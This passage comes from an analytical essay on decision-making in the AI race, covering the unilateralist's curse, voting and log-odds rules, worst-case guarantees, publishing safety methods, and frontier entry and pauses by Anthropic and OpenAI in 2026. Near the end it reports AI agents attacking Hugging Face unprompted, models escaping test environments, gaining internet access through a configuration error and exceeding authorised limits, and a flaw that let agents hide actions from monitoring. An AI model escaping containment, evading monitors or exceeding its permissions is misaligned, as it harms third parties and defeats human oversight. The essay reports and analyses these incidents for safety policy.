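With four laboratories the figure is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

None of the laboratories in this example is selfish, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. As the group grows, the average of their estimates gets closer to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets further above the truth.

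Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction. At first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he did harm. They are more confident that Thomas Austin did harm in 1859 when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, something many other people could have done but hadn't.

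The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something useful. Suppose a common rule on development speed is worth +1 but needs the consent of all five laboratories. If each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the rule fails 58 percent of the time.

The model assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. That is roughly true of publishing a trick, but the value of entering the frontier depends on how safe the new laboratory is.

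### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the bias would disappear if everyone did the same. They suggest three ways to do this.

Sharing their evidence and reasoning would help the laboratories most, but it takes time, they may not know who else has the trick, and they may still disagree afterwards. The dispute can also be about whether to share at all, and a laboratory that describes a dangerous trick to its rivals to ask whether to publish it has already revealed it to them.

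If the laboratories can't talk, each can still correct for the curse by itself. Its decision to publish only matters if all the others have decided not to, so it should ask what the trick would be worth in that case. Suppose V is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A laboratory that knows only that its own estimate is positive should be 84 percent confident that publishing is good. If it learned that the other four had negative estimates, its confidence should fall below 1 percent. It should therefore publish only if its estimate is well above zero. If true values follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues put the best threshold at 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* rightly warns against assuming that the curse afflicts every agent, because actors who correct for it lose much less. But to correct for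 it, they need to know roughly how many others there are, how large the errors tend to be and whether the others are correcting too.

The third remedy is to let somebody else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The laboratories could follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or let one arbitrary member decide. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference the next year. A laboratory that can't arrange a vote can imagine one and publish only if it expects a majority to approve.

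The table shows how often five laboratories would take a harmful or a useful step under different rules. The percentages follow from the normally distributed errors described above.

| Rule | Harmful step (V = −1) | Useful step (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One laboratory decides for all | 16% | 84% |
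| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring everyone to agree prevents nearly all harmful steps, but it also blocks more than half of the useful ones. Voting does much better as long as the errors are independent. If all five laboratories made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful step would be 16 percent under every rule except the one with the higher threshold. The curse would not arise in that case, but the laboratories would also learn nothing from one another.

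Another difficulty is who gets a vote. Limiting the vote to those able to take the step excludes anyone who could have developed that ability but decided that doing so was a bad idea. A vote among frontier laboratories, for example, would leave out everyone who chose not to build frontier AI because of the danger, as well as the billions of people whom the result affects.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up an objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise against their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg probably wouldn't have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had first imagined a vote among his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past because deference to authority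 was holding people back too much. The second answer does little to justify frontier laboratories acting alone, because they earn money and prestige by moving first.

### When other groups reason the same way

A loss that looks too small to matter can become large when repeated. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking causes about 8 injuries per million crossings. Someone who did this once a day for 60 years would have a 16 percent chance of injury. Similarly, a laboratory that ignored every loss below 0.1 points could publish 20 papers that each lose 0.09 points and never notice the total loss of 1.8 points.

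If each paper does more good than harm and the effects simply add up, ten papers are ten times as good as one. But papers that would each be worthwhile alone can do net harm together if their gains overlap while their losses add up. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that ten groups are each considering a safety paper. The first to appear would add 0.3 points to the world's probability of success, and each later one would add half as much as the one before. Each paper also takes half a month from everyone, which lowers that probability by 0.1 points. One paper then does 0.2 points of good, and two do 0.25. All ten together gain about 0.6 points and lose 1, so they do harm.

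Suppose one group expects the others to reason as it does. Under *evidential decision theory*, it judges each choice by what it would expect to happen given that choice. Its decision to publish is evidence that the others will publish too, so it compares ten papers with none and decides not to publish. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, leads to the same comparison because the group is choosing the output of a way of reasoning that all ten share. It should therefore pick the output that works best when all ten follow it.

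Under *causal decision theory*, the group counts only the effects of its own choice, which doesn't change what the other nine do. It should therefore estimate how many of them will publish and work out what one more paper would add. It should publish if no others will. If three others will, its paper would gain less than 0.04 points and lose 0.1, so it should not publish.

In this example the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If all ten groups care only about the world's probability of success, both methods show that each group is wrong to count its paper as if it were the first. If the groups can't coordinate, each could publish with a probability of about 23 percent, which gives an expected gain of 0.19 points and is better than everyone declining. If they can coordinate, two should publish.

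The disagreement is real when publishing also brings a private reward. Suppose each group values the prestige of a paper at 0.15 points. That is more than the 0.1 points lost, so publishing is better for each group whatever the others do, and a group that reasons causally will publish. But if all ten publish, each ends up 0.25 points worse off than if none had. A group that is sure the others reason exactly as it does has a good argument for not publishing, though the argument is weaker if their decisions are only loosely related to its own. Laboratories that hire similar people and read the same arguments probably make somewhat correlated decisions, but nobody has measured how much.

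### Probability or log odds

A group that has settled on what to evaluate still has to combine its hypotheses into one score. So far we have averaged probabilities. In 2022, Yudkowsky suggested measuring progress by humanity's *log odds* of survival instead. If the success probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds in bits are log₂(p/(1 − p)). Each extra bit doubles the odds.

The two measures can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a laboratory thinks alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard. Its research would help in the easy case, but the lost time would halve the chance of success in the hard one.

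| Hypothesis | Success probability | Change in points | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is fairly easy | 90% → 93% | +3 | +0.56 |
| Alignment is very hard | 1.0% → 0.5% | −0.5 | −1.01 |
| Average | 45.5% → 46.75% | +1.25 | −0.22 |

If these probabilities are right, the laboratory should go ahead, because the world is more likely to survive. *On expected utility, part 2* supports this kind of averaging with a series of choices. Suppose you would give up saving one person for certain to get a coin flip that saves five, and would give up saving five for certain to get a flip that saves fifteen. Then you should also give up saving one person for certain to get two flips that save fifteen if both come up heads, even though that gamble fails three times out of four, because making the first two trades in turn leads to the same gamble.

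Maximising average log odds can even lead someone to prefer ignorance. If the success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 percent, the average probability is 0.55 percent. But the average log odds correspond to a probability of about 0.32 percent, so someone using that measure would prefer a certain 0.5 percent, and would also rather not find out which case is true.

Log odds are more useful than percentage points for comparing estimates with someone who is much more or less optimistic. Suppose one researcher thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and another thinks it is 99 percent. A great advance might lower the first estimate to 10 percent and the second to 98 percent. The first drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but the two are similar in log odds, at 1.17 and 1.01 bits. The researchers can then discuss how good the research is without first agreeing on how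 likely humanity is to survive.

Log odds may also be a better guide if the probabilities leave out work that people will do later. Suppose later research will multiply the odds by 64 whichever hypothesis is true. A 1 percent chance then becomes 39 percent, but a 0.5 percent chance becomes only 24 percent. Going ahead now does far more harm in the hard case, through lost time, than good in the easy case, so the laboratory should not do it. However, the laboratory could reach the same decision by averaging the final probabilities, and it should do that if it can, because a success probability is supposed to include later work.

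### Guarantees for the worst case

Both kinds of average need a probability for each hypothesis. A regulator may not have probabilities that everybody accepts, and may instead want a rule that works in every case it can't rule out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when this is possible. Gan's regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling of 0.0492 a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than twelve months late. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research will be. A productivity of 1 means that research works as well as in Gan's main scenario, where he assumes that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

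For any rule to keep both promises, productivity must be at least 0.57, which Gan shows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing it to the ceiling requires a stock of knowledge of ln 57, or about 4.05.
3. Even if all computing power goes to safety research, knowledge grows by at most 0.236 a month at a productivity of 1. Reaching 4.05 therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
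4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows twelve more, so there are 30 months in all. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, the research can't finish in time.

This is a minimum, because a laboratory that spent everything on safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore considers a rule under which the laboratory spends the first twelve months on safety alone, then follows the usual development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50. If everything left over goes to safety, the rule meets both guarantees at any productivity of 0.69 or more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether such a rule exists.

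The regulator therefore needs a *productivity bound*, the lowest productivity it can't rule out. If research might achieve almost nothing, the regulator can't honestly promise both a strict ceiling and a deadline. If the bound is 0.69, it can promise both, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and get no services until development finishes at month 30. Evidence that productivity is at least 1 would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent.

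A guarantee can also be weaker than it appears. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. Gan's rule has a much lower risk, 8 percent at a productivity of 0.69, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

If a single laboratory decides by comparing worst cases, its decision depends heavily on which cases it includes. The research programme that gains the world 1 point and takes six months from everyone would do 3 points of net harm if a year were worth 8 points. A laboratory that includes this case and chooses the option with the best worst case should not go ahead, even if it thinks the case has a one-in-a-million chance. A laboratory could instead minimise its largest possible regret. If a year is worth between 0.13 and 8 points, the largest regret is 3 points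 from going ahead and 0.94 from holding back, so it should hold back. If the upper limit is 3 points instead, the largest regret from going ahead is only 0.5, so it should proceed.

Worst-case rules make the most sense for a public promise that many people with different beliefs have to rely on. A laboratory weighing one project usually has at least rough probabilities, and using a worst-case rule would waste that information.

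### Which inputs decide the answer

A sensitivity analysis shows which estimates deserve more work. Suppose the laboratory's initial estimates are a win share of 0.20, a gain of 5 points, a loss of six months, and a value of 1 point per year. The programme then has a net benefit of half a point. The table varies one input at a time over illustrative ranges.

| Input | Range | Net effect in points | Break-even |
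|---|---|---|---|
| Win share | 0.05 to 0.40 | −0.25 to +1.5 | 0.10 |
| Gain in the laboratory's own success probability | 1 to 8 points | −0.3 to +1.1 | 2.5 points |
| Time cost | 12 months to 0.6 months | 0 to +0.95 | 12 months |
| Value of a year | 8 points to 0.13 points | −3 to +0.94 | 2 points |

The value of a year matters most because people disagree about it most. No estimate of the time lost within this range would make the programme harmful, so spending a month refining that estimate would probably not change the decision.

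Changing one input at a time can also make a project look safer than it is. The programme would still do good if the win share were 0.15, the gain were 4 points, or a year were worth 1.5 points, but if all three were true, it would do 0.15 points of harm. Moderate errors on several inputs are often more plausible than one extreme error, especially if the same person made all the estimates.

A laboratory should also use the average value of a year rather than the most likely one. Suppose a year has a 70 percent chance of being worth 0.5 points and a 30 percent chance of being worth 6. The programme will probably do good, because the more likely value is below the break-even value of 2. But the average is 2.15, so the programme does 0.075 points of harm in expectation.

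### Waiting for better evidence

If the laboratory could find out which of these two values is right, it would go ahead only if it were the first, and would then gain 0.75 points. The first value has a 70 percent chance of being right, so the laboratory would gain 0.525 points on average. Without the information, the best it can do is abandon the programme and gain nothing, so perfect information would be worth 0.525 points.

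Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose an outside study would identify the right value 80 percent of the time, and the laboratory would go ahead only if the result was favourable. The laboratory would gain 0.75 points with a probability of 0.56 and lose 2 points with a probability of 0.06, for an average gain of 0.30 points. Even if the delay reduced the programme's gain by almost half, waiting would be better than going ahead now or abandoning the programme.

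The study would be worth far less if the laboratory were already fairly confident. If the chance of the higher value were only 10 percent, going ahead now would gain 0.475 points on average, and waiting for the study would gain 0.50. Waiting would then be a mistake if the delay lost more than about 3 percent of the programme's gain. A study that couldn't change the decision would be worth nothing.

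Waiting is more attractive because publication can't be undone, while a laboratory that keeps a technique private can still release it later. But the option to release it later loses value as rivals get closer to finding the technique themselves, and other safety researchers have to work without it in the meantime. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance what evidence it is waiting for and when it expects to have it, so that it doesn't postpone the decision indefinitely.

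### Estimates by interested parties

All of this assumes that errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. But a laboratory usually wants to go ahead, and its researchers may have careers, shares or years of work that depend on the decision. If all five laboratories in the publishing example overestimated the value by 0.5, the chance that at least one would publish a harmful trick would rise from 58 to 84 percent. Under majority voting, it would still rise from 3 to 17 percent, because voting cancels only errors that differ from voter to voter.

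In 2023 Conjecture argued that both the curse and the rewards for capability work justified a higher standard of evidence. It wanted the case for any deliberate acceleration to be overwhelming, not just plausible, in the way that people demand unusually good reasons for theft. Rohin Shah replied that these incentives did not match his experience at DeepMind or at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre. He also thought hardly anybody had tried to persuade safety researchers to speed AI up. A later commenter asked critics to show that the harm outweighs the benefit before demanding extra scrutiny.

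Shah is right that incentives differ from place to place, and a general suspicion can't replace an estimate. But Conjecture's basic point holds wherever a laboratory would profit from the answer. Nobody can tell when a case has met the standard of "overwhelming", so a number is more useful. If a laboratory might have overstated the gain by a factor of 1.4 and understated the loss by the same factor, the estimated gain should be at least 1.4 × 1.4, or about twice, the estimated loss. The research programme, with a gain of 1 point and a loss of 0.5, only just passes, and it would fail if either factor could be 2.

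The laboratory should base the size of the correction on its record, if it has one. If its past projects leaked to rivals twice as quickly as it predicted, it should double its next estimate of the time others will lose. Someone who has already made that correction should not also demand an overwhelming case, because that would correct for the same bias twice. The bias can also go the other way, since people who have publicly called for a pause may find it hard to admit that a particular delay would achieve little.

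A laboratory can make its estimates harder to bias by writing down its break-even value before anyone estimates what a year is worth. Otherwise, a team that learns it needs a value below 2 points may find reasons to estimate 1.8. The laboratory can also ask people who gain nothing from the project to make the estimates, and ask its own staff how they would judge the same proposal from a competitor. If they would want the competitor to stop, they should be able to name the fact that makes their own case different.

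## When the trade is net negative: three worked decisions

An action does net harm if tv > G, where t is the number of years lost, v is the value of each year in points, and G is the gain. As before, G = w(a′ − a) + Δw(a′ − b). The first term is the laboratory's own improvement, weighted by its win share. The second is any win share it takes from rivals, weighted by how much safer it is than they are.

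### Conditions for a net loss

Any one of the conditions below is enough to make the trade net negative. Each example starts with the research programme's figures (a win share of 0.20, a gain of 5 points, half a year lost, and a value of 1 point per year) and changes one or two of them.

- w < tv/(a′ − a), if the win share stays the same. The laboratory is too unlikely to win for its own improvement to matter much. The programme does harm if the win share is below 0.10.
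- a′ − b < tv/Δw, if the whole gain comes from extra win share. The laboratory isn't safe enough compared with the rivals it displaces. If it takes 5 percentage points of win share from them, it must be at least 10 points safer than they are.
- n > ln[(1 − a)/(1 − a′)] / ln[(1 − b′)/(1 − b)], if one aligned AI is enough to protect everyone and the actors' successes are independent. Too many other developers lose time. Here n is the number of rivals and b′ is each rival's success probability afterwards. In the earlier example of a laboratory with four similar rivals, the limit is 3.1.
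- v > G/t. Time is too valuable to give up. For the programme, the limit is 2 points a year.
- d < h − G/(sv). Rivals copy the method too quickly. They would have found it themselves after h years, they copy it after d years, and it makes their research faster by a fraction s, so the time cost is s(h − d). Suppose s is 50 percent, h is one year and a year is worth 4 points. The programme then does harm if rivals copy the method within six months.
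- (1 + m)tv > G. Other groups follow the example. Here m is the number of imitators who take as much time from everyone but add nothing new. The programme survives one imitator with no net effect, and a second makes it harmful.

### Publishing a safety method

Suppose a laboratory has found a method that makes models easier to oversee and cheaper to train. It will use the method whether or not it publishes it, so publishing helps only if other developers adopt the method too. Amodei relies on this kind of adoption when he argues that Anthropic can reduce the risk from everyone's models, because other companies can use published safety techniques.

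The rivals have a combined win share of 0.80, and the method would move their alignment work forward by six months. If a year is worth 1 point, bringing dangerous AI forward by a month loses 0.083 points. We can borrow a guess from the three-factor estimate that moving safety research forward by a month gains a tenth as much, or 0.0083 points. If every rival adopts the method, publishing gains 0.80 × 6 × 0.0083, or 0.04 points. Bringing dangerous AI forward by 0.48 months would cancel that gain.

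Whether the trade is net negative therefore depends on the externality ratio, the months of capability progress that come with each month of safety progress. The break-even ratio here is 0.48/6, or about 1 to 12. The table shows a better ratio and a worse one, and all the inputs are illustrative.

| Case | Externality ratio | Dangerous AI arrives earlier by | Gain | Loss | Net effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
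| Favourable ratio, all rivals adopt | 1 to 30 | 0.2 months | 0.040 | 0.017 | +0.023 |
| Unfavourable ratio, all rivals adopt | 1 to 4 | 1.5 months | 0.040 | 0.125 | −0.085 |
| Favourable ratio, a quarter of rivals (by win share) adopt the safety part | 1 to 30 | 0.2 months | 0.010 | 0.017 | −0.007 |

The value of a year doesn't affect whether the trade is net negative, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally as long as the factor of ten holds. So someone who values a year at 0.1 points and someone who values it at 8 points can agree about publishing, even though they would disagree about almost everything else in this section.

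In the last row, most rivals take the cheaper training and ignore the oversight. It is harder to take one without the other when the same feature provides both the safety and the commercial benefit, as with RLHF. Such a method has a worse externality ratio, but more developers will use it. A method with no commercial value may have no side effects, but it may also have no users.

A careful laboratory has another reason to hesitate before publishing. If it is 10 percentage points safer than its rivals, and publishing lowers its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points, overall safety falls by 0.025 percentage points, which is enough to cancel the gain in the first row. A laboratory that believes it is much safer than everyone else can use this argument to keep almost any useful method secret, so someone should check that belief.

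Sharing the method privately might make the unfavourable case net positive. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon of Convergence Analysis, who suggest that interpretability researchers choose safer topics or share their results only with selected people. Suppose the laboratory gives the method to safety teams at companies with a combined win share of 0.60, and a tenth of the side effects get out. The gain is 0.03 points and the loss is 0.0125. Sharing does net harm if more than 24 percent of the side effects get out, and leaks are a risk because safety teams work in the same building as people who want cheaper training.

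The essay opposes nearly all such caution, arguing that researchers do worse work when they can't talk freely and that the people who most need to see alignment research are those building powerful systems. A reply accepts these drawbacks but recommends deciding case by case. The essay's author responds that fear biases those decisions, making people doubt any uncertain benefit from their work but readily believe that a single paper will speed up AI. I think that's a fair description of some researchers, though a researcher who wants to publish has the opposite bias.

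Outsiders can check the externality ratio more easily than most numbers in this subject. Before publication, someone without a stake in the result can train two small models at equal cost, one with the method and one without, and measure general ability and the fault the method is meant to fix. After publication, outsiders may be able to tell from rivals' technical reports whether those rivals use the method for oversight or only for cheaper training.

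### Entering the frontier

A safety-focused company is deciding whether to start building frontier models. It expects to take a win share of 0.20 from the existing developers, and its probability of success would be 0.40, compared with 0.30 for them. Entry therefore gains 0.20 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If the extra competition brings dangerous AI forward by half a year, and a year is worth 4 points, entry also loses 2 points, so the net effect is zero.

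The break-even value of 4 points a year is higher than the published estimates for an ordinary year, but lower than Greenblatt's for a well-timed pause near the end. It changes quickly with the company's safety advantage and with the time cost:

| Safety advantage over rivals | 3 months lost | 6 months lost | 12 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 points | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 points | 16 | 8 | 4 |

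The largest advantage in the table comes from a reader's guess about Anthropic. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley supposes there is about an 80 percent chance that things go right if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does. Another reader expects Amodei to think the risk with Anthropic in charge is much lower, possibly below 1 percent. Both figures are guesses, and the break-even value nearly doubles between them.

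Amodei calls his strategy for Anthropic a "race to the top". Anthropic is supposed to show that careful practices are possible, so that competition makes other companies adopt them. His case doesn't depend on Anthropic winning, and he says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. To help spread Anthropic's practices, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which ones attracted them. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this.

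If entry raises every rival's success probability by r, we add (1 − w)r to the world's gain. With a win share of 0.20 and an r of 2.5 points, this adds 2 points, the same amount as the company's own chance of winning. The break-even value for half a year then doubles to 8 points. For a company that expects to lose most of the time, the effect on its rivals is the more promising part of the argument.

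But rivals can copy speed as well as caution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and he thinks the "top" is still far too low. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

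A company can also compare leading with following closely. Suppose leading raises rivals' success by 2.5 points and following raises it by 2. If the company's win share stayed the same, leading would be worth an extra 0.4 points. At 4 points a year, that would justify bringing dangerous AI forward by at most about five weeks.

The harm from speeding up AI also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal. If he is right, a company that entered six years ago mostly took away months in which researchers could have learned little, provided the later period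 didn't get shorter. By the same argument, a company that speeds up the frontier now is taking the most valuable months from everyone, so Amodei's reason for pacing is also a reason to worry about leading.

Amodei wants to continue because he doesn't want to leave the technology to authoritarian states, and because he believes AI can cure most major diseases within five to ten years. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) makes a similar case for continuing, and adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Having many developers is good on that view, but it usually increases the danger in the race models.

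A company's rules also affect how safe it is when it wins. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as its models become more capable. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This makes sense if a pause would let a less careful developer win. But it also means that some of Anthropic's wins would come in close races where it continued without adequate safeguards. The change protects Anthropic's win share and probably lowers its safety advantage.

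Critics also doubt that Anthropic can judge its own case fairly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was already winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford the tests and waiting periods Amodei wants to make compulsory, while a newcomer may not be able to. Even if both criticisms are right, the rules could still be good, because rules that protect the leaders' profits may also limit the number of companies in the race.

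Amodei answers that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone, so he is asking for a law. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. According to Tech Trenches, his example in October was Mythos, a model the company held back from February to June.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* predicts that if safety-minded people stayed away from the frontier, the same companies would exist with fewer people who care about the danger, and fewer well-known researchers whose warnings governments would believe. The reply to it grants this but says the companies would presumably make less progress too. It adds that great caution by the first developer is probably necessary for survival, but experts strongly disagree about whether it is enough. If it isn't, *a* is low even for the most careful company, and its advantage over the others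 can't be large.

In this example, the trade is net negative for the world if the developer's safety advantage is below 10 points. The public evidence for such an advantage is thin. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei calls this a warning for the whole industry and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The difference in severity is consistent with a safety advantage, but it hardly establishes one of 10 points.

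Outsiders have begun to examine both companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The review found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

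METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate doesn't show how much time Anthropic's work takes from everyone else either, since nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

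To estimate the safety advantage, the same evaluators would have to run the same tests at each company and publish the results. For instance, they could compare how often agents try to escape their restrictions and how many attempts the monitors catch. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same access an employee has. Mowshowitz says neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

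### Pausing alone

Now suppose that the company has entered and is considering a pause of about five months while its rivals carry on. The pause would cut its win share from 0.20 to 0.05. Because the company is 10 points safer than its rivals, the world would lose 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. The pause would also delay the frontier by 0.2 years, giving everyone that much more time, so it does good only if an extra year is worth more than the break-even value of 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 points.

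The company may also use the pause to become safer. If w′ is its win share afterwards, the whole change is

ΔS = tv + w′(a′ − a) − (w − w′)(a − b)

If the pause raises the company's chance of success by 5 points, the middle term adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points, and the break-even value falls to 6.25. The improvement adds little because the company is now so unlikely to win.

Dearnaley uses this kind of reasoning to defend Anthropic's position that everyone should slow down but that Anthropic won't stop alone. With his figures of 80 and 60 percent, the same pause would lose 3 points and would break even if extra time were worth 15 points a year. But a company less safe than its rivals should pause even if extra time is worth nothing, because the world gains whenever that company loses win share.

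People who think alignment is very far from solved also have less to lose from a pause. If the company's chance of success is 5 percent and its rivals' is 3, the pause loses only 0.3 points and breaks even at 1.5 points a year. This may explain some of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If China raced on, he would restart development and go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

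### How much time a pause gains

The 0.2 years in the example comes from assuming that the company's five-month pause delays the frontier by half as long. If the delay is only a quarter of the pause, the break-even value is 15 points a year, and if it is the full five months, the value is 3.75. If a rival is level with the company and doesn't react, the pause may not delay the frontier at all.

When the leader slows down, rivals that copy it slow down too, without choosing to. The AI Futures Project expects restraint in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. But in Gan's model, rivals that do their own research slow only partly when one laboratory nearly stops.

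Anthropic's recent delay shows that the length of a pause can differ greatly from the time it gains. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said it had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, until at least January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had caused it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

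According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, but it continued smaller experiments in the meantime, which will make up for part of the delay. The company also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Amodei would like a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

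Lifland's group modelled all three measures. The first two columns below give its median projections, which are very uncertain. The other two columns apply this section's formula, assuming for illustration that a year is worth 8 points and the safety advantage is 10 points.

| Measure | Projected delay to advanced AI | Gain in points | Largest acceptable loss of win share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 0.04 to 0.07 | About half a percentage point |
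| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 to 4 weeks | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3 to 6 percentage points |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | 2 to 5 months | 1.3 to 3.3 | Win shares need not change if it binds everyone |

In the last two rows, the shorter delay is for AI that can fully automate AI research, and the longer one is for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland thinks the projected pretraining delay is slightly too low. He also calls it generous to assume that the legal waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

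A six-week delay can shrink to a few days because a company that postpones one training run keeps its researchers and chips. Similarly, in Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research stretches an 18-month period to only 22.1 months, because the supply of computing power keeps growing.

If the delay sets Anthropic's capabilities back by only a few days, the company also loses only a few days of its lead, not six weeks. A six-week loss would mean the projection is far too low, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which suggests investors weren't worried about the lead. But this is weak evidence, since Tech Trenches notes that a change to a stock index forced some funds to buy the shares that day.

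### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times because of incidents with its own models. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused again for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

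During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and the company repaired these before restarting. Suppose OpenAI has a win share of 0.30 and the repairs raised its own success probability by 1 point. The world's chance of success then rose by 0.3 points, even if no other company slowed down. Slowing the whole frontier by 11 days instead would have added 0.24 points, at 8 points per year of slowdown. A short pause can therefore be worthwhile for the repairs alone, especially if the company loses almost no win share.

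OpenAI also shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Withholding a finished model protects the public from it and may deprive rivals of something to copy, but it gains little time if the developer keeps using the model for its own research. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said that companies could withhold new capabilities but that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

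### Whether rivals slowed

By early December 2026, rivals had mostly responded to one another with promises. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff, before Amodei's September essay, that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui adds that agreement could be difficult. After the essay, Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh record that heads of other laboratories also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for pacing.

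None of this amounts to slower research. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed and has no penalties. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal has no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

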